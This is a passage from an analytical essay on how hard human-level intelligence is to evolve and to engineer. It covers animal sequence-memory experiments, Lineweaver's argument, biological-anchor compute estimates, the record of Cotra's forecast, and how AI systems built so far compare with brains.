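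If the model is right, this is strong evidence against a long series of lucky inventions between apes and people. But it doesn't rule out a single invention, however improbable, and as with Hanson's locks, the speed of the change doesn't show that it was easy.

### Language and culture

Researchers have had trouble finding any single ability that only people have. Mills and colleagues point out that tool use, abstraction, communication and the passing on of learned behaviour all occur in other animals. Language looks like the clearest exception, though it may also build on older abilities. Fitch (2019) argues in *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language* that animals have many concepts they can't communicate. On this view, much of what language needs already existed in animal minds, and human ancestors had to find a way to express and combine it.

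The ability to make speech sounds was probably not the main obstacle. The essay *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* notes that gestures or taps could supply a large enough vocabulary, and that human brains may have grown before people could speak distinctly.

Another explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. An educated adult, for example, knows mathematics that nobody could have invented alone. Comparing a crow with that adult means comparing what one animal worked out in a few years with what people have worked out over thousands of generations. Much of the difference may therefore come from accumulated knowledge rather than from the brain itself.

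Culture can also magnify small differences between brains. *Efficiency fosters cumulative culture across species* describes research on iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Learners hear only a small sample of the language, so only the patterns that people can infer from little evidence survive. Over many generations, this strengthens the learners' initial biases. A slight change in the brain could therefore have had large effects without much further evolution.

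But culture can't be the whole explanation. In *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language*, Jon-And, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) point out that great apes learn well but can't acquire human language. If general learning and culture were enough, apes should be able to acquire it. Some biological change must have come first, and the researchers think it was a better memory for order.

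### The sequence-memory hypothesis

Someone who forgets the order of words can't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, propose that only people remember sequences faithfully. They collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals, and found that animals often confuse a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or with two greens, sometimes even after thousands of trials.

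They explain the errors with a trace-memory model. Each stimulus leaves a trace that starts to fade when the stimulus ends, and the animal remembers only how strong each trace is. Suppose a one-second flash leaves a trace of strength 1, which halves during the next flash. Red then green leaves red at 0.5 and green at 1. Green then green leaves green at 1.5 and no red. An animal can use the faint red trace to tell the two sequences apart, but it has no record of which colour came first.

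The model also explains a puzzling result from an experiment on zebra finches, which Lind and Jon-And (2025) describe in *Sequences and animal intelligence*. The birds learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. If they had learned the rule "the first and last sounds match", they should also have responded to ABBA and BAAB, but they mostly didn't. The last three sounds of those patterns are BBA and AAB, which the birds had learned to ignore, so birds relying on recent traces would not have responded.

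A better memory for order may be rare because it makes learning harder. An animal that can distinguish 1,000 stimuli, and responds only to the latest one, has 1,000 situations to learn about. If it attends to ordered pairs, it has a million, and if it attends to ordered triples, a billion. Most will never occur, but the animal still has far more to learn. Lind and Jon-And suggest that this added difficulty has kept other species from evolving language. A long childhood and a culture that organises what children learn would make the difficulty more manageable.

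### Testing bonobos and chimpanzees

The 2017 survey contained no suitable tests of great apes, our closest relatives. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested four bonobos. A touchscreen turned blue or yellow for one second and, after a gap of 0.3 seconds, turned blue or yellow again. The left button earned food after one order of the two colours (AB), and the right button earned food after the other three sequences (BA, AA and BB). The bonobos averaged about 2,370 trials each, and in the last 120 they were still right only about half the time. One of them, Kanzi, did slightly better over the whole experiment, at 61% to 63% on every sequence. Five university students did a nearly identical task and reached about 80% after an average of 22 trials.

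Two of the bonobos also took a simpler memory test, in which they saw one colour and later had to pick it from two colours. They were right 85% to 88% of the time with no delay, 57% to 58% after five seconds, and no better than chance after ten. A further experiment tested whether their memory worked like fading traces, but the results were inconclusive.

The students had an advantage. They had dealt with ordered sequences all their lives, whereas two of the bonobos had just spent many hundreds of trials on a task where only one colour mattered. Perhaps the apes could remember the order but didn't realise it mattered. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, tested this possibility by giving the order an obvious purpose. An experimenter dropped two items into an opaque tube above a box. If a ball of paper went in first, it blocked the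 tube and kept a reward from falling out of reach. After any other sequence, the tube held no reward, so the participant did better to choose a smaller prize elsewhere. In a second version, the same order signalled a reward in a separate box, so the paper had no physical effect on the outcome.

| Participants | Paper physically holds the reward | Order is only a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, 12 test trials | 81% correct | 69% correct |
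| Children aged 3 to 11, 12 test trials | 78% correct | 52% correct |
| Chimpanzees, up to 300 planned test trials | None of the three that finished reached the target; one did so after 324 trials | Neither of the two that started finished |

No monkeys got past the training. In the version where order was only a signal, ten-year-olds did no better than three-year-olds, and only the 11-year-olds did as well as children given the physical version. Reindl and colleagues conclude that people partly learn to look for sequences and that earlier studies exaggerated the gap between people and apes, though they accept that a large gap remains.

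Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025)* that the monkeys' failure and the chimpanzees' slow progress support their hypothesis. They add that the successful chimpanzee might have relied on fading traces. To test this, they suggest comparing how well an animal tells AB from A, from BA, and from B alone. An animal with only fading traces should find these increasingly difficult, because AB and B both end with a strong trace of B and differ only in a weak trace of A. An animal with a faithful memory should find all three about equally easy.

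The two groups agree that people are much better at these tasks but disagree about why. The children's results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, because a ten-year-old presumably has a human memory and still failed. But the children had only 12 trials to discover the rule, while the bonobos had thousands. One chimpanzee succeeded with a physical cue, but this is weak evidence that the cue made the difference, because there was no comparable chimpanzee without one.

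### Lineweaver's argument

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver takes the single origin of human-level intelligence as evidence that evolution has no tendency to produce it. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he criticises the idea that there is an "intelligence niche" which other species would fill if we left it empty. He calls this the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the film in which other apes develop human abilities once people lose theirs.

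Supporters of the search for alien civilisations, such as the astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan, had pointed to fossils that show brains growing larger relative to bodies over time. Lineweaver answers that we chose to track brain size because ours is extreme. Nose length in the ancestors of elephants would show an equally impressive trend. In most lineages that split from ours, relative brain size stayed about the same.

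Birds and dolphins are exceptions, since their brains grew after the split. Lineweaver attributes this growth to the genetic machinery that birds, dolphins and people inherited from their common ancestors. He also notes that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years but have not built a radio telescope, which is his test of human-like intelligence.

Lineweaver is right that a trend in our own lineage tells us little about evolution in general. The argument from shared ancestry matters more for his question about aliens, who wouldn't share our genes, than for AI, since engineers can study the brains that this ancestry produced. The ability to build a telescope is also a poor test of intelligence. Dolphins have no hands and can't light a fire underwater, as he partly concedes, but a machine with a dolphin's intelligence would not have those handicaps.

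His strongest point is that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved independently on several continents. But every trait that evolved repeatedly had to evolve somewhere first. Insects were the only flying animals for roughly 100 million years before pterosaurs appeared, and a biologist living then might have concluded that flight was unique to insects. Our species, by comparison, is only about 300,000 years old.

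### Why no other species got there first

Shulman and Bostrom offer another reason why we have no equals. People have driven many species extinct, perhaps including other humans such as Neanderthals, and are now the planet's dominant tool users. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be the only one on their planet, even if human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.

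This can explain why no rival has appeared since people spread around the world, but not why none appeared before. People reached Australia some 50,000 or more years ago, and the Americas much later. By then, monkeys had lived in South America for over 30 million years without developing anything like human technology.

Some of the earlier absence is easy to explain. Lineweaver asks who occupied the intelligence niche one or two billion years ago, and Mills and colleagues answer that nobody could have, because the air still held too little oxygen. They also raise the possibility that an older industrial civilisation left no recognisable trace, which is hard to disprove but has no evidence behind it. In any case, large-brained animals appeared only late in Earth's history.

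A rough calculation shows what their history implies. Suppose that the step to a technological species became possible 20 million years ago, when dolphins already had large brains, that it has since had a constant chance of happening somewhere on Earth, and that Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. The table shows how likely the first technological species would be to arrive at about the time humans did, counting only planets where the step happens before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

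| Average wait for the step | Chance that it happens after 15 to 25 million years |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.00003% |
| 5 million years | 4% |
| 20 million years | 19% |
| 100 million years | 8% |
| 1 billion years | 1.5% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.9% |

A very short average wait is almost impossible, so the step was not one that any clever animal would soon take. But humans also arrived early in the 1.12 billion years available. If the step were extremely hard, it would be equally likely to happen at any point in that period, and we would expect clever animals to have been around for much longer before humans appeared. Humans' early arrival favours an average wait of 20 million years over one of a trillion years by a factor of about 20.

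That factor is probably too high, because it compares the hypothesis of an extremely hard step with the wait that best fits the date. It also depends on how long suitable animals have existed. If they have existed for 100 million years, the best-fitting wait is 100 million years, and the factor falls to about four. The evidence therefore somewhat favours a step of moderate difficulty, but does not rule out a fluke.

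The calculation also makes the pre-emption argument less important, because we should expect to be the only technological species whether or not humans held other animals back. With an average wait of 20 million years, the chance of a second such species appearing in the 300,000 years ours has existed would be only about 1.5%, even without human interference.

### From a crow to general AI

If human intelligence is mostly a matter of size, an engineer who has built something as capable as a raven already has the main ingredients. A person has about 43 times as many neurons as a raven, which raises the central estimate of the compute needed to run such a system from 2×10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The increase from a great ape is only about threefold. Shulman warns that AI might then go from the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee to that of a person in little time. The engineer would still need a design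 that keeps improving as it grows. Primate brains apparently had one, but nobody has seen a bird's brain scaled up to human size.

If the missing ingredient is a faithful memory for order, it may have been hard for evolution to produce but easy for engineers to build. As Lind and colleagues note, a chess program can store every move of a game. A computer keeps red-green distinct from green-red unless someone designs it not to. Engineers would still face the other half of the problem, which is getting a machine to learn what to do with so many possible sequences.

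Cultural explanations imply that a machine with a human brain's abilities but nothing to learn from would be more like a person raised without language than like a scientist. However, a machine wouldn't have to build a culture from scratch, because people have already written much of theirs down.

The worst case for engineers is that human ancestors evolved some rare feature of brain wiring that nobody has identified. Enlarging a machine with crow-level intelligence might then only make it better at what crows can do, and its success on those tasks would not show what was missing. But engineers can test for this far faster than brains could evolve, by enlarging the machine, giving it problems that no crow can solve, and changing the design if it fails.

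## How AI systems built so far compare with the biological estimates

Researchers can check the biological estimates against existing AI systems that do some of what animals and people do. The simplest check is to find an animal and an AI system that do one task about equally well and compare how much computation each uses.

### Honeybees and an image classifier

Cotra had assumed that a transformative system would run on roughly as much compute as a human brain. As evidence, she had claimed that bees and computer-vision programs do about equally well on visual tasks with similar amounts of compute. In 2021 Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested that claim on one of the hardest visual tasks honeybees can learn.

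The bee results came from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four more pictures, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. In training, the matching picture was identical to the sample, but in the hardest test it only belonged to the same category, such as plant stems or landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did no better when the pictures were identical, so their main difficulty may have been seeing the pictures. Shor estimated that each one looked to a bee like an image 20 pixels wide.

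For the machine, Shor picked a neural network that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues had published in 2019. It sorts images 32 pixels wide into five categories after seeing one example of each, and it was right 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five categories, but their pictures were probably harder to tell apart. The comparison of compute went as follows:

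1. A bee's brain has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. With Carlsmith's middle values, it performs about 1.3×10^10 FLOP/s.
2. The mushroom bodies, which probably do most of the relevant work, are about a third of the brain and perform about 4×10^9 FLOP/s.
3. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, each choice takes 2×10^10 FLOP.
4. The network needs about 2×10^7 FLOP per picture, or a thousandth as much.

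The five-second figure is a guess, and Carlsmith's values could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. Taken at face value, though, the result suggests a transformative system might need only a thousandth of the brain's running compute. When Shor put that into Cotra's forecast, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to 2035, but Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was unfair to bees. A bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement, while the network needs only the features that help it sort pictures. Probably only the bee could cope with drawings or other unfamiliar kinds of image. Shah also suspected some bees knew the right answer but flew elsewhere because they wanted something else. He guessed that a transformative system would need about a twentieth of the brain's compute, rather than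 a thousandth.

Shah's first two objections are the important ones, because a specialised program should beat a generalist at its speciality. In Shor's extreme example, a computer can add two six-digit numbers in one operation, while a person's brain performs a quadrillion or more operations while working out the answer. We can't infer from this how much compute general AI needs. Sorting pictures is a better test than arithmetic, but a specialised program has the same kind of advantage there.

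The bees also learned much faster. They made about 80 rewarded visits to the maze before testing, and nobody had taught them to sort by category, whereas the network was trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures.

### Running a large language model

Language models are a fairer comparison because they do many different things. They are neural networks trained mainly to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies rarely publish their models' sizes. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, guesses that one recent generation of Anthropic's Claude Opus uses about 450 billion parameters for each token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and are roughly analogous to the strengths of synapses in a brain.

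Each parameter in use takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a token would take 9×10^11 FLOP. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, the model would run at about 4.5×10^13 FLOP/s. That is about a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, as Shah guessed, though the match is partly luck because the company could run the same model several times faster or slower. Even if the figure were ten times too low, the model would still be far below the 10^18 FLOP/s or more that the 2008 roadmap gave for emulating a brain.

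The model is also small compared with the human cortex, which has about 150 trillion synapses. Nesov assumes that the model uses about an eighth of its parameters at a time, which implies 3.6 trillion in total. A small network trained on a lot of data can match a larger one trained on less, and language models are trained on far more text than any person encounters. The brain may need its extra synapses to learn from less data, so the comparison doesn't show that a parameter is equivalent to 40 synapses.

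### Training compute on one scale

Cotra's lifetime anchor compares the computation used to train an AI with the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up. It starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years, which she adjusted upward to a middle estimate of 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP.

Her other anchors are higher. Three of them assume an ordinary neural network about as large as a brain, and they differ in how long each attempt at a task lasts before the system gets feedback on whether it succeeded. The same number of attempts needs millions of times as much computation if each takes years rather than seconds. Another anchor uses the size of the human genome as the size of the network.

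OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Its successor GPT-4 probably took about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a forecast by the research institute Epoch AI. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

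| Training run or anchor | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10^23 |
| One human brain over 32 years | 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10^25 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Less than 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after her adjustment | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| Runs that power supplies might allow by 2030 (Epoch AI) | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Cotra's neural-network anchors | 10^31 to 10^38 |
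| Evolution anchor | 10^41 |

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including some that advanced the state of the art. He said outsiders had overestimated the company's training compute, and he credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. backslashN notes that the figure includes the training that follows the initial stage of predicting text.

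Outsiders had guessed higher for Anthropic's largest model, Mythos. *My picture of the present in AI* put it at about 10^27 FLOP, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* put it at about 1.3×10^27. McCandlish's statement covered only "most" models, so Mythos may still have exceeded 10^26. Nesov now uses a figure of 3×10^26 for Fable 5.0, a model of the same class.

Grok 4's training took as many operations as 500 brains perform in 32 years. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, enough to run about 56,000 brains at 20 watts over the same period. By these estimates, the brain performs about 100 times as many operations per joule as the hardware that trained Grok 4.

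The evolution anchor should be compared with all the computing used to develop AI, not with a single training run, because its 10^41 FLOP includes every failed lineage, while a training run leaves out the experiments that led to it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. Grok 4's training cost about $490 million, or roughly a dollar per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, $9 billion buys about 10^28 FLOP. Even if the whole industry has used 100 times that amount since it began, the total is 10^30 FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the evolution anchor.

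Companies are also unlikely to get near 10^41 FLOP by spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and its cost about 3.5-fold. At those rates, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP around 2046 and cost more than half a million times the world's present annual output.

### What the systems can and cannot do

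Systems trained with this much compute can do some things that only a few people can do, and others that nobody had managed. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October, the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that a specialist who had spent years on the conjecture said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

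AI systems also have considerable practical abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which a freely available model broke into six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index of general capability. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, when Epoch gave six leading models, including Fable 5.2, real tasks from its staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. These systems therefore fall short of general AI, although they have surpassed the best human mathematicians on some problems.

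Language models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, whereas a child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. This comparison overstates the child's advantage, because evolution has already shaped the child's brain, while a language model begins with random parameters. Once trained, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Shor thinks this resembles what a bee does in a maze more closely than training does. On that view, training corresponds to part of evolution as well as to growing up, so we should expect it to take more compute than a brain uses in a lifetime.

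AI systems are also weak at physical skills. In 1988 Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He thought this was because perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had had much less time to evolve. AI has since improved greatly at recognising images, but no robot can yet fly, forage and build a nest as a crow does.

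This uneven pattern makes it harder to apply estimates from animals. A crow's brain may use most of its compute to control its body and process its senses, and only a little to solve puzzles. If so, a machine could be far better than a crow at mathematics while using less compute, and still be unable to do most of what the crow's brain does.

The same pattern makes it hard to say whether AI has confirmed or refuted the lifetime anchor. Training GPT-4 took 20 times the anchor's 10^24 FLOP and did not produce general AI, so that much compute was not enough with the methods of 2023. But the anchor assumes that engineers have a starting design and a learning method as good as a child's, and GPT-4's developers had neither.

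### The record of Cotra's forecast

Cotra's report forecast transformative AI around the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. By February 2026, when Scott Alexander reviewed her forecast for Astral Codex Ten, most forecasts under discussion fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander asked how a model with such good assumptions had been so far off.

The forecast compares the compute that general AI needs with the "effective compute" that companies can afford. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. Alexander relied on a 2025 assessment of the forecast by John Crox, who checked its inputs against Epoch's data. Cotra and a later model built on hers had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over six years, the faster rate multiplies effective compute by 1.5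 million instead of 2,200.

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. The rest of the error came from physical compute, partly because Cotra ignored the trend towards longer training runs.

Cotra based the 30% mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part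 of the forecast.

The comparison in the table also needs adjusting for better algorithms, because Cotra's anchors assume those of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7×10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is above the adjusted lifetime anchor but about 140 times below the lowest neural-network anchor. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would close that gap in about two years. Crox's recalculation with Epoch's figures gave a date of 2030.

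One reply to Alexander's defence of the forecast argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to the whole method still stands. Multiplying several rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. It fails if even one guess is unrelated to the thing being estimated, and the critic thinks this is true of the guess about how much compute general AI needs. The critic's main example is the evolution anchor, which mostly counts computation in the nervous systems of worms.

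Alexander had answered a similar complaint by noting that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The forecast date would barely change if it were based only on a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours or days. The critic still argues that if a method produces some absurd estimates, we have reason to doubt its sensible-looking ones too.

Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether AI has gone through the kind of unforeseeable change that Yudkowsky expected. In 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more computation when they run. Alexander regards this as a bend in an otherwise smooth trend, while the critic sees a change that Cotra's method could not anticipate. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6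 a year for models that don't reason this way. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The critic seems right on this point, because counting operations in animal brains would not have predicted either development.

The rest of the dispute is harder to settle from the record. Cotra's biggest mistake was about algorithms rather than biology, so it is only weak evidence against the anchors. Correcting it doesn't show that the anchors were right, because the corrected forecast only matches what many people now expect, and those expectations could be wrong. The evolution anchor has hardly been tested, because the forecast gave it so little weight.

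### How much the choice of network matters

Engineers can test how much architecture matters by training two kinds of network on the same data with the same amount of compute and seeing which does better. Biologists can't run the same test on a parrot and a monkey, because the animals also differ in their bodies, senses and upbringings.

Most leading language models are transformers, which compare each new token directly with earlier ones. An older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They attributed most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

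Other comparisons have found nearly equal performance. Maximilian Beck and colleagues reported in 2025 that a modernised LSTM predicted text slightly better than transformers trained with the same compute. In image recognition, Samuel Smith and colleagues found in 2023 that convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, matched transformers at similar compute, although researchers had widely assumed that transformers would do better at large scale. Several families of network seem able to perform about equally well once engineers have refined them, but an unrefined one can perform much worse.

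Refinements within an architecture family also matter. Many recent transformers are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that using an eighth of the parameters per token gives the same benefit as about three times as much compute, and using a thirtieth gives the same benefit as about six times as much.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, they mostly measure how well a network predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this measure can forecast how strong a model will be after initial training, but doesn't account for the later stage that teaches it to solve problems. Second, networks with equal scores can have different abilities. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues found that models with a fixed-size memory matched transformers on many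 tests but were worse at copying information from earlier in a text. Adding a few transformer layers fixed this. The difference faintly resembles the one proposed between people and apes in the sequence-memory hypothesis, since a transformer can look back at the exact order of what it has read, while a model with a fixed-size memory must rely on a compressed summary.

The other weakness is that a comparison at one scale may not hold at another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. The same could be true of brain layouts, so a bird's might match a monkey's at three billion neurons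 but fall well behind at the size of a human brain.

The successful networks are also less varied than brains. All of them consist of layers of simple units and learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Their similar performance suggests that many patterns of connections can work, given a good learning method and enough data, but it doesn't show that many learning methods would work.

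### Whether AI is another independent origin

If AI arose independently of animal intelligence, it would be the most unusual origin of intelligence yet. Its hardware has no cells, and its designers didn't copy the neocortex, the bird's pallium or the octopus's vertical lobe. Some similarities to brains have appeared without anyone designing them, which looks like convergent evolution. For example, networks trained on photographs develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys do.

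Artificial neural networks did, however, begin in the 1940s as simplified models of neurons, and AI researchers have borrowed from neuroscience ever since. Defenders of biological anchors use this against Yudkowsky, arguing that if engineers are partly reverse-engineering the brain, the compute a brain uses is relevant to how much they will need. But the more weight one gives this argument, the less one can count AI as an independent origin of intelligence.

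Training data is a bigger problem than borrowed design for treating AI as an independent origin of intelligence. A language model learns concepts, methods of reasoning and facts from text that people wrote, and these took thousands of generations to accumulate. Birds evolved their problem-solving separately from ours using some of the same inherited parts, whereas AI uses very different parts but learns from the products of human problem-solving.

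By a rough calculation, this inheritance could be as large as 6×10^34 FLOP, or 600 million times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. That would be the total if about 60 billion people have ever been born, the figure used in the Doomsday Argument, and each brain performed 10^24 FLOP. This is a generous upper limit, because many of those people died young and most of their thinking left no trace in any text. But even a millionth of it would be 600 times the compute of the training run. The brains that did this thinking were also the result of evolution's much larger search.

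The compute used to train a language model therefore measures what it takes to build such a system in a world that already has human culture. It can't replace the evolution anchor as an estimate of the compute needed to produce intelligence from nothing.

DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any person at Go by playing against itself, without human examples, so not every ability has to be learned from human text. But people gave it the rules, which let it simulate the result of any move perfectly, and a system acting in the real world has no such rules to use. Nobody has yet trained a system as general as a large language model without human text or recordings. If someone did, the amount of computation needed to train it would be much better evidence about how hard intelligence is to find.

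The new construction in the Unique Games proof shows that a model can go beyond the solutions in its training data. That doesn't make the model's intelligence independent, because much of the ability behind the discovery is inherited. The same is true when a human mathematician who has learned from other people proves a new theorem.

AI should therefore not count as another success in the earlier calculations about twenty lineages, which concerned how often animals with simple nervous systems evolve flexible cognition. AI did not start from a simple nervous system. It is relevant instead to Shulman and Bostrom's third premise, that a problem evolution could solve is not extremely difficult for engineers. They wrote in 2012 that the evidence for human ingenuity had to come from outside the argument, and the systems built since then provide some.

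Engineers' progress on AI also avoids the selection bias that affects evidence from our own origin. People would exist and could ask how hard AI is even if every attempt to build it had failed, so this progress is ordinary evidence about how hard the task is for engineers, whichever view of observer selection is right.
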